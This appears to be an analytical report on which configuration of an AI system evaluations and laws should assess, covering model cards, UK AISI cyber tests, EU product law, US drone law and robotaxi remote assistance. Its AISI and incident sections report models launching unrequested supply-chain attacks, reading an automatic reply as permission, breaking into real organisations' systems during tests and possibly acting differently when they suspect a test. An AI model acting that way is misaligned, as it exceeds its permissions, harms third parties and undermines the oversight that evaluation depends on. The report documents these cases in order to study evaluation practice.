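The card describes Mythos inconsistently, as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive" safeguards in the summary. The summary must be more accurate, because Mythos refused malicious requests for code about as often as other recent Claude models did. A low score for Mythos on a dangerous task could therefore mean either that the model can't do the task or that it refused to.

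The helpful-only version reduces this problem, but its results are evidence about a closely related model rather than Mythos itself. Its parameters must be different because its refusals are different, and Anthropic took it from an earlier stage of training. Anthropic found that this version still refused occasionally and that some of its scientific faults might be worse than those of the final model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results that are a reason not to treat a helpful-only version as the same model without safeguards. Astra scored 0.40 on one protein test and its helpful-only version scored 0.35, while on a test of how viruses enter cells the scores were 0.42 and 0.45.

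Anthropic sometimes applies a finding about one configuration to the other. In June it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and stated that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model was the same. This inference is reasonable for behaviour that comes from the weights, but less certain where a classifier interrupts the work or another model takes over. The names are also easy to confuse. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the June models, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

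### A Critical model and a public version that refuses

OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in much the same way, but without giving the configurations separate model names. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, the company assigned Astra the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model to receive it. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

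- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Both conditions concern what the model can do, and OpenAI adds that Astra can do it "with the right tools and access". Most customers don't have that access. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for such work, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's charts of Astra's hacking ability show results with Daybreak Blue access, according to a note beside them. A customer who saw only the charts could easily expect too much of the default product.

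The Critical level also requires OpenAI to take precautions internally, both against outsiders who misuse Astra and against harmful actions that Astra takes without permission. Astra could take such actions during training, before it has any customers. OpenAI therefore encrypted the stored copies of the parameters and paused internal work that didn't meet its new rules.

Tests of the model alone can make the public product look less safe than it is. On a set of cyber requests written to get past refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 percent. OpenAI's product adds classifiers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these catch nine in ten of the requests that Astra fails to refuse. The share that gets through is then

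$$(1 - 0.915) \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.0085$$

or about 0.9 percent, instead of 8.5 percent. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, which is optimistic, since a request that misleads the model may also look innocent to a classifier.

Refusals can make the model look less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63.33 percent, or 90 percent if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as correct. Those scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. With $c$ correct answers, $r$ refusals and $n$ questions, there are at least three ways to calculate a score:

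$$\frac{c}{n} = \frac{38}{60} \approx 63\% \qquad \frac{c}{n-r} = \frac{38}{44} \approx 86\% \qquad \frac{c+r}{n} = \frac{54}{60} = 90\%$$

OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80 percent, so Astra is below it by the first formula and above it by the other two. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra on other biology questions, excluded refusals, as the second formula does. This assumes the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the rest. The third formula gives an upper limit, which suits a company that wants to be cautious.

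### The UK institute's test without classifiers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra and published the result on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks took place in a simulation and damaged no real systems.

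AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the environment had no internet access and that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The automatic reply was also part of the tested configuration, and the rate might have been much lower if a person had answered "no".

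The 29.2 percent figure therefore applies to a pre-release model, without classifiers, in a simulated world where nobody was really supervising it. It doesn't measure how often Astra does such things for customers. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. This could bias the result either way, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real or behave better if it suspects a test. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same outside a simulation.

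The figure also mixes what Astra can do with what it tends to do. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been able to complete more attacks than it tried. The tendency seems to vary greatly between settings, because OpenAI found the opposite ranking in its own test. It gave both models extremely hard security tasks and recorded whether they tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none, again without cyber safeguards. OpenAI based the test on a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra may have learned to avoid break-ins in this situation without becoming equally cautious in others. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

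A later AISI test gives a clearer measure of capability, because the models did what AISI had asked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run. The models' safeguards were off again, and the network had automated protection but no staff to respond to an attack.

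### Which configuration to test

AISI turns classifiers off "to measure underlying capability", as OpenAI puts it. This is useful because a thief who copied the weights would not have to copy the classifiers, and Anthropic lists controls against such theft among its protections against biological risk. The supplier may also give more people access later, as OpenAI planned to do through Daybreak Blue, and its own staff work with the model before the public safeguards are finished. Even the strongest configuration tested may understate what the parameters can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because a better harness, more time or further training might reveal more capability.

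When AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers get GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Most people will only use the released version. Testing it is also the only way to find out whether the safeguards work together and how much they hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop harmless work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

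A company deciding how closely to guard its weights or isolate its training runs should rely on tests of the strongest configuration, and so should authorities that advise possible victims. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but cautioned that the test didn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected network. A firm choosing an assistant for its accountants should instead look at tests of the released version.

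A company needs both kinds of test before deciding whether to release a model, because it has to know how much harm its safeguards must prevent and whether they prevent it. If there is time for only one test before release, testing the strongest configuration seems better, because a low score there is some reassurance about every weaker configuration. A low score for the released version could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards are blocking it, in which case the ability could appear as soon as the supplier adjusts a filter.

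Publishing a model's parameters narrows the gap between the two configurations, at least for users with the skill and hardware to set up the stronger one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that safeguards on such models are easy to bypass because no one controls access.

Withholding a capability also protects people only until open models catch up. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap also held for Astra, an open model with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027.

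A developer who publishes weights can still try to keep a capability out of them, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well and selectively for open protein models, but that the effect might not survive further training by someone else. If the model never learned a capability, there is nothing for a safeguard to withhold, though a determined user may be able to add it.

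### The network connection

The strongest configuration can also include something its testers don't know about, such as an internet connection. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the internet.

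Anthropic meant to test a system made up of a model and its harness, working on an isolated set of practice targets. The system it actually tested also had a working internet connection. The connection was part of that system, but the three organisations were not. It changed the environment the system could act on, although the parameters and safeguards stayed the same.

The same thing happened at Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI. OpenAI reports that Irregular meant to isolate its exercises, but a configuration error let the models reach the public internet. AISI had connected its models deliberately, so that they could find their own tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's.

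AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. These counts don't give a rate for each model, because one run can contain several actions and AISI may have run some models more often than others. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used.

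These incidents affected how Anthropic judged its next model. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour "low" instead of "very low", because recent disclosures about models in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The higher rating seems right even though configuration errors made some of the incidents possible, because the open connection doesn't explain why the models used it against real organisations.

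AISI disabled internet access for the Zero Energy test, but an error in the simulated network's router gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. Mathur reports that AISI concluded the models had in effect begun with part of the network already compromised. AISI plans to test two starting positions next time, one inside the network and one outside.

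## Products that need a distant server: EU product law and US drone law

Many products on sale lose some or all of their functions when they can't reach a remote server, so a law about their safety has to specify whether the server is part of the product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, its new Product Liability Directive and the US statute on drones all include at least some remote components. None of them relies on the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and they treat a neural network on a server much like any other software there.

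A robot vacuum cleaner is a convenient test case because makers can connect it to a server in several ways. The maker's own server software may plan the robot's route. The robot may instead rely on a general-purpose model that another firm offers through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over a network. Or the robot may plan its own route and use the cloud only for backups.

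### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. Its definition of a product includes the product's "remote data processing". According to recital 11, makers should secure the whole product, whether it handles data on the user's device or on the maker's server. Most duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026.

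The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. It is not binding, but it breaks the test into three conditions, which SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) summarises. Remote processing is part of the product only if all three hold:

- The processing takes place at a distance from the product.
- Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
- The maker designed and developed the software, or somebody did so under the maker's responsibility.

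"At a distance" typically means outside the user's own environment, so a data centre qualifies, and a server down the road can too. The condition about functions covers any function, however minor, and a manual alternative doesn't automatically exclude the remote one. Starting the vacuum from an app is still a function even if the owner can also start it with a button.

The vacuum with the maker's own planner meets all three conditions. The maker has to include the planner in its risk assessment. It also has to deal with security flaws in the planner for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years, but this duty doesn't require it to keep the server running. If the maker learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in the planner, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning.

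Renting servers from a cloud company does not change the planner's status, because the test is who developed the software, not who operates it. The rented infrastructure stays outside the product because Recital 12 excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the maker's responsibility.

The vacuum that uses another firm's model meets the first two conditions but normally fails the third, because the maker didn't develop the model and the supplier didn't develop it on the maker's behalf. SCHUTZWERK applies the same reasoning to general storage from an outside provider. It treats the storage as a dependency whose risks the maker has to assess, like those of any bought-in component. The maker of the vacuum must therefore consider what happens if an attacker takes over the model, but it doesn't have to make the model comply with the Act.

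The maker's own software often sits between the robot and the model. It might run on the maker's server, turn camera pictures into a request, send the request to the model and check that the answer won't send the robot down the stairs. This harness meets all three conditions, so it is part of the product, but the model is not, even though both are involved in planning. If the maker had commissioned the model to its own specification, the model would probably be part of the product too. A supplier's general model, lightly fine-tuned for floor plans, is a harder case, but using one seems closer to renting a model than to commissioning one.

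Whether the backup service is part of the product depends on who wrote its software and whether the robot uses the copies. Suppose the maker's software stores the robot's map of the home, and the owner can restore it after a reset. The backup service is then part of the product, even though the robot can clean offline, because the maker wrote the software and the robot would lose a function, restoring the map, without the server. If the copies sit in another firm's general storage service, that service is a dependency. If the maker keeps the copies only for its own statistics and the robot never uses them, the processing is outside the product because no function depends on it.

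Under the test, the status of planning software also depends on how the maker supplies it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that an app on a user's phone is a product, but a web application opened only in a browser is not, unless it supports the functionality of a product. A planner that draws cleaning routes on a website would therefore be outside the Act unless a vacuum depended on it.

Some businesses feared that the test would cover their entire computer systems. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), a technology trade association's submission, describes a case in which most of a firm's network directly or indirectly serves its mobile app. Recital 11 limits the problem because it covers remote processing only as far as the product needs it and does not require measures to secure the maker's network as a whole.

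The limit is still unclear for software updates. Orrick reads the guidance as excluding the infrastructure that distributes security updates. SCHUTZWERK considers the maker's update service part of the product, because receiving updates is one of the product's functions. The two readings may concern different machines. The update service that a robot contacts supports a function of the robot, while the systems that copy update files between the maker's data centres support the maker. A robot maker that sends customers new model parameters every month would need to know which of its update systems are part of the product.

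Cloud services may also fall under NIS2, a separate EU directive on organisations' security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that an industry coalition still sees a risk of duplicate duties under the two laws. How the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act is also unsettled. In June 2026 the Commission told its advisers that it tentatively aimed to adopt guidance on this by the end of the year, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026).

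### The Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 concerns compensation for people hurt by a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The new directive expressly defines software as a product, including software that people use over a network.

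Three definitions in Article 4 deal with remote parts. A *related service* is a digital service connected to a product, without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions. A *component* is anything integrated into a product or connected with it, whether a physical part, software or a related service. A component is within the *manufacturer's control* if the manufacturer connects or supplies it, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. Control also includes the ability to supply software updates.

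Suppose that in 2027 a woman in Lisbon buys the vacuum with the maker's own planner. A server fault later mixes up her map with that of a customer in Lyon. Her vacuum follows a plan for the Lyon flat and parks at the top of her stairs, where she trips over it in the dark and breaks her wrist.

The planner is a related service because the robot can't plan a route without it. That makes the planner a component, and it is within the maker's control because the maker supplies it. A robot vacuum that parks at the top of a staircase is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a court would probably find the robot defective, even though nothing in the robot itself was broken. The maker would then have to pay for her injury.

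The maker might reply that the robot had no defect when it left the factory. Manufacturers can often use this defence, but the directive removes it when the defect comes from a related service or software within their control. Without this exception, the woman might have no claim against the maker under the directive, because the fault arose on a server months after she bought the robot.

The robot's maker is also liable for the defective robot if the mistake came from another firm's model, because the maker chose to connect the model, which makes it a component within the maker's control. The model's supplier may be liable as well, as the manufacturer of a defective component, in which case the woman can claim the full amount from either firm. The supplier has a defence if the defect was due to the robot's design or the maker's instructions, which could apply if, for example, the maker's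 harness had sent the model the wrong map.

The Cyber Resilience Act therefore doesn't treat the rented model as part of the product, while liability law does, because the two laws have different purposes. A duty to secure software is of little use unless it falls on somebody who can change the code, and a robot maker can't repair another firm's model. But the maker can pay compensation, and it is better placed than its customer to recover the money from the supplier.

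According to the directive's recitals, a maker doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending a brand. If the woman had linked her vacuum to a hobbyist's route planner through an open interface, the maker would probably not be liable for the hobbyist's mistakes. The maker would have a weaker defence if it had advertised the planner as part of the robot.

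The recitals also exclude internet access, since a robot maker doesn't control the internet provider. But a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can itself be defective. If the vacuum stopped wherever it was when the Wi-Fi failed, even on the top step of a staircase, the maker could be liable for not giving it a safer response.

Because the law is a directive, member states must pass national legislation to give it effect, also by 9 December 2026. Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act of 1989. The national laws will differ, because member states may, under certain conditions, hold makers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

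If a member state is late in putting the directive into national law, injured people generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The state's courts have to read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. Products placed on the market before the changeover remain under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software. Two neighbours with the same robot vacuum and the same server could therefore have different rights after the same fault if one vacuum reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

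### The American definition of a drone system

US drone law treats the network connection as part of the regulated system. Section 44801 of title 49 of the United States Code defines an *unmanned aircraft* as one that nobody can directly control from within or on the aircraft. An *unmanned aircraft system* is the aircraft plus the "associated elements" that its operator needs to fly it safely and efficiently in the national airspace. The definition expressly includes communication links and the components that control the aircraft.

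Aviation has a practical reason for drawing the line there. In an ordinary aeroplane, the controls and the cables or wires that connect them to the wings and engines are on board, so inspecting the aeroplane includes inspecting them. A drone's controls are on the ground, and a radio link replaces the cables. If the law covered only the part that flies, it would not cover the controls, although a fault in them could still bring the aircraft down.

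The definition covers associated elements regardless of who made or owns them. If a delivery drone needs a commercial mobile network to receive commands, the network link is part of the system, even if the telephone company doesn't know about the drone. If the drone also needs another firm's AI model on a server to avoid other aircraft, the model is an associated element too. A server that only sends the customer a receipt is not an associated element.

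A server that chooses the order of deliveries is a less clear case. The drone can fly safely without it, but perhaps not efficiently, and the definition uses both words. "Efficiently" probably refers to flight through shared airspace rather than to the delivery company's costs. On that reading, the server is outside the definition unless its choices affect things like whether the battery will last.

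Including the link means somebody has to plan for losing it. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, the pilot must check before each flight that the control links work. The pilot must also make sure the drone would pose no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if the pilot lost control of it for any reason.

For larger or more complex operations, the agency can require the precautions to be built into the design. Its airworthiness criteria for Matternet's M2 delivery drone require the aircraft to respond automatically and immediately to a lost link with a safe, predetermined action, such as landing or circling. Matternet must also specify a minimum link quality, and the drone may not take off if the link is below it.

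However, the M2's certificate covers only the aircraft. The ground equipment and the link have to meet specifications instead. The regulator has found it useful to certify the aircraft separately, even though its statute treats all three as one system.

### The three tests side by side

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a remote part counts as part of the product if the product would lose a function without it and the maker is responsible for its software. The Product Liability Directive also requires loss of function, but it replaces responsibility for the software with the maker's control, which includes consent. The drone statute's only test is whether safe and efficient operation requires the part. The last column of the table assumes that the same remote part serves a drone.

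| Remote part | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | US drone statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own planner | Part of the product | Component | In the system if needed for safe and efficient flight |
| Another firm's model, connected by the maker | Dependency to assess | Component | In the system if needed for safe and efficient flight |
| Another firm's general storage, used to restore maps | Dependency to assess | Probably a component, if the maker connected it | Usually outside |
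| Network connection | Normally only a channel | Outside, but the product must cope with losing it | In the system if it carries commands the drone needs |

An engineer can easily check for loss of function by switching off the server and seeing what stops working. But this test doesn't distinguish between losing a map backup and losing a collision warning. The drone statute does, though applying it requires a judgement about safety that an engineer can't make just by disconnecting the server.

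The responsibility condition gives duties to a firm that can carry them out, but it also lets makers change how much counts as their product by buying software instead of building it. A vacuum maker that replaces its own planner with a rented model has less software to bring into line with the Cyber Resilience Act, although its customers depend on a server no less than before. Addleshaw Goddard notes that an update can be a "substantial modification" if it materially changes data flows or dependencies in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. Sending pictures of people's homes to another company could well qualify, and the updated vacuum would then be a new product in law.

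### When the supplier changes the model without notice

All three tests identify which parts belong to the product or system, but they work less well when a part stays in place and its contents change. A supplier can put new parameters behind the same network address, under the same name and at the same price, without any sign of the change on the robot. The parameters in use can even change from one request to the next, as when Claude Fable 5 automatically passed certain risky requests to an older model.

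Suppose the rented model has always answered the vacuum's requests with two numbers, a direction and a distance. A new version is better by most measures, including recognising furniture, but it sometimes adds a polite sentence such as "I can see 3 chairs". The harness takes the first number it finds as the direction, so it reads the 3 as a direction and the vacuum drives into walls. A version that plans well in nearly every room but often fails to notice glass doors would be worse, because the maker could run the robot for weeks without seeing the fault.

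A test based on loss of function misses this change in the planner from Monday to Tuesday because it only compares having the planner with having none. The vacuum still receives a route every time it requests one, so it has lost no function.

The responsibility condition creates a further gap. If the maker changes its own planner, it has to consider whether the change is a substantial modification. But the rented model was never part of the vacuum, so when the supplier changes that model, it probably isn't modifying the vacuum at all. The maker still has to keep its risk assessment accurate, but it can't assess a change it doesn't know about. Addleshaw Goddard advises firms to review their supplier contracts to ensure they are told about vulnerabilities. That wouldn't necessarily cover the polite sentence, which is a change in behaviour and not a security flaw.

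The Product Liability Directive works better, at least for the injured person. The maker consented to the connection, and that consent plausibly covers the supplier's later versions, including those the maker never heard of. A maker that chose a service knowing the supplier could change it seems to have a weak argument that it agreed only to the version it tested.

Claimants may struggle to prove their case under the directive, because the software version that ran on the night of the accident may no longer exist by the time the case reaches court. The directive lets courts order defendants to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. These rules make it easier to get compensation after an accident, but they don't provide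 any warning beforehand.

The drone statute would include the changed model if safe flight depended on it, but a pilot's usual checks would not reveal the change, because the link would still work and the server would still answer promptly, though with different parameters. Meeting a link specification for maximum delay and minimum signal strength does not show that the model still recognises power lines. The pilot is responsible for flying only a system in a condition for safe operation, and that condition can change during a flight.

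Makers can close much of the gap by contract. They can pay for a fixed version of the model, require notice before the supplier retires it, and have every reply include a version number that the robot stores. They can also send the model the same fifty test rooms each morning and stop the fleet if the answers change. This test would catch the polite sentence on the first day, but it would catch the problem with glass doors only if the test rooms included enough glass doors.

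Small makers may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. The AI Act helps them somewhat by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to maintain up-to-date documentation for firms that build on their models. But it sets no notice period, so a maker could learn about a new version only after its robots have started using it.

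## Driverless taxis with remote staff: Waymo and Cruise

The remote part of a product can also be a person. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, but the cars can send questions to staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had a similar arrangement in San Francisco until 2023. Whether such a car drives itself depends on what the staff do, and the car industry has standard terms for this.

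### Who drives, and who handles a failure

The vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association. *J3016* sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to who does two jobs.

The first job is the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, reacting to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include choosing the destination. The second job is the *fallback*, the response when something important fails or the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for, such as a particular district in dry weather. Whoever performs the fallback may have to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. This can mean parking on the shoulder, but SAE also accepts a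 stop in the lane, depending on the failure and the circumstances.

| Arrangement | Who performs the driving task | Who performs the fallback | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car steers and brakes, and a driver supervises | Car and driver together | Driver | 2 |
| The car drives, and a person is ready to take over, possibly from a distance | Car | That person | 3 |
| The car drives within set conditions, and remote staff may advise it | Car | Car | 4 |
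| A person steers and brakes from a distance | Remote driver | Remote driver | Not automation |

SAE calls the teleoperation of a car *remote driving*, and a remote driver can overrule the car's own software. In *remote assistance*, the car still does all the driving, and a person advises it only when it meets a situation it can't manage. For example, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and an assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells it to proceed. SAE International (2021) classifies a car as Level 3 if a person remotely drives it past an obstacle, and as Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the car gets past by itself.

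The person's contribution can be substantial in either case. SAE lists recognising objects and planning manoeuvres as driving tasks, yet identifying the bag and drawing a new path around roadworks both count as assistance. SAE's distinction depends on who carries out the driving in real time and who makes the final decision, not on who supplies the judgement. A Level 4 car may therefore need help to finish its trip, as long as it can stop safely without help.

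Nobody outside the company tests whether a car's level is correct. SAE uses the level to describe what the maker designed the feature to do, so a car does not lose its level because it performs badly on a particular road. Waymo describes its cars as fully autonomous, but SAE advises against the word "autonomous" and says a system that depends on communication with outsiders for important functions should be called "cooperative".

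### One request for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The published file of replies opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from the driverless truck company Aurora. It also includes a letter from Waymo dated 17 February. That letter and Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describe what happens when a car sends a request for help.

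A Waymo car's software contacts remote staff when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently proceed. Nobody at Waymo watches a car in case it gets into trouble. In one of Waymo's examples, a car reaches roadworks where the cones are arranged unusually, and the software sends staff a question about which lane the cones are meant to close.

The request goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The assistant sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D image of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The assistant can tell the car which lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether the inside of the car is clean. A separate team, based entirely in the United States,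 handles collisions and talks to the police.

The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for remote staff to answer. According to Waymo, the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If an answer arrives, the car compares it with what its sensors currently detect and may delay or reject it. One Waymo video shows a car postponing a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

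This check works best when the advice is outdated or ignores something the car can see. It works less well when the car has asked for help because it can't interpret what it sees, since it then has little independent basis for rejecting the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites a finding by federal accident investigators that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

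Waymo states that if a car loses its connection to the staff, it can continue driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. The car may also simply stop if it determines that to be safest. It may later drive on by itself, or Waymo may have to send someone to collect it. Aurora makes a broader commitment that its truck will perform a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if a specialist doesn't respond "for whatever reason".

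Waymo told the senator that it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets its US team prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training. Tesla allows remote staff to drive its taxis at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

### Delay and distance

Waymo gives its median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car moving at 25 miles per hour travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250, so a remote driver would be steering by out-of-date pictures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

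An assistant's advice takes much longer to arrive anyway. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the time a person takes to look and respond, is "a matter of seconds". If an answer took five seconds, the car could travel 56 metres before it arrived, and the extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines would hardly matter. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a safe limit for remote assistance.

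Its objection about licences seems more relevant, because an assistant who misunderstood what a stop sign on a school bus requires could give the wrong answer even over a perfect connection. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a licence recognised there, not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and retrains everyone every six months.

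### Forty-three cars per assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is

$$\frac{3000}{70} \approx 43 \text{ cars per assistant}$$

Seventy people can't steer or continuously watch thousands of cars, so most Waymo cars must be driving themselves most of the time.

It doesn't show how many cars each assistant supports at once, because some of the fleet is parked or charging. Waymo's mileage gives a better estimate. Its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles in an average hour, which is 340 miles per assistant on duty. Assuming the cars average 15 miles per hour in service, including time at traffic lights, about 1,600 are on the road at an average moment, or about 23 per assistant.

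These figures don't show how often the cars need help, and all seven companies refused to give Markey that number. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests isn't material to judging the system, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. It added that requests per mile have fallen over time. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo also declined the following month to tell city supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars.

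Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, told AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls to remote staff may be a concern for a company's costs but are not a safety problem in themselves. He thinks the danger is that a car will fail to call when it needs help. This is a good argument as long as staff are free to answer the calls.

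### Cruise in 2023

The frequency of remote help at Cruise became public, though not by the company's choice. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended its driverless permits. The next month, The New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the operation, that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles to help the cars. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied in an online forum that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time on average, in complex urban environments. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

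Many readers took the two figures as rival accounts, one of a car that constantly needs help and one of a car that hardly ever does. But the first measures how often help begins and the second how much of the time it lasts. If a car averages speed $v$, travels distance $d$ between the starts of two sessions, and each session lasts time $s$, the share of time with assistance is

$$f = \frac{s}{d/v} = \frac{s v}{d}$$

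Suppose the cars averaged 10 miles per hour in city traffic. They would then cover 2.5 miles in 15 minutes and 5 miles in 30 minutes, and the length of session that fits both reports follows directly:

| Distance between sessions | Time between sessions | Session length at 2% | Session length at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 miles | 15 minutes | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 5 miles | 30 minutes | 36 seconds | 72 seconds |

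Those lengths are plausible for looking at a scene and answering a question. If the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, the sessions would be a third shorter. The calculation assumes that both sources counted the same kind of session, which isn't clear from either. The remote worker also may not have been helping throughout a session, and the car might not have been stuck without help.

The share of time that cars need help is useful for planning staff. If each car needs an assistant 4 percent of the time, one assistant can serve at most 25 cars, and at 2 percent at most 50, provided the requests arrive one after another. Waymo has 43 cars per assistant, which is within that range. At 340 miles per assistant-hour, Waymo's staff could handle a request every 5 miles, since each assistant would get 68 an hour and have 53 seconds for each. Waymo's cars may well need help far less often than Cruise's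 did, but the staffing ratio alone doesn't show that.

In practice, a company also needs more remote staff than the average workload requires, because requests arrive unevenly. It can predict much of the ordinary variation, since the problems different cars encounter, such as a blocked street or a double-parked van, are usually unrelated. The prediction fails when a single event causes hundreds of cars to request the same help at once.

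### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes asked staff for confirmation before crossing, a precaution left over from the service's early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

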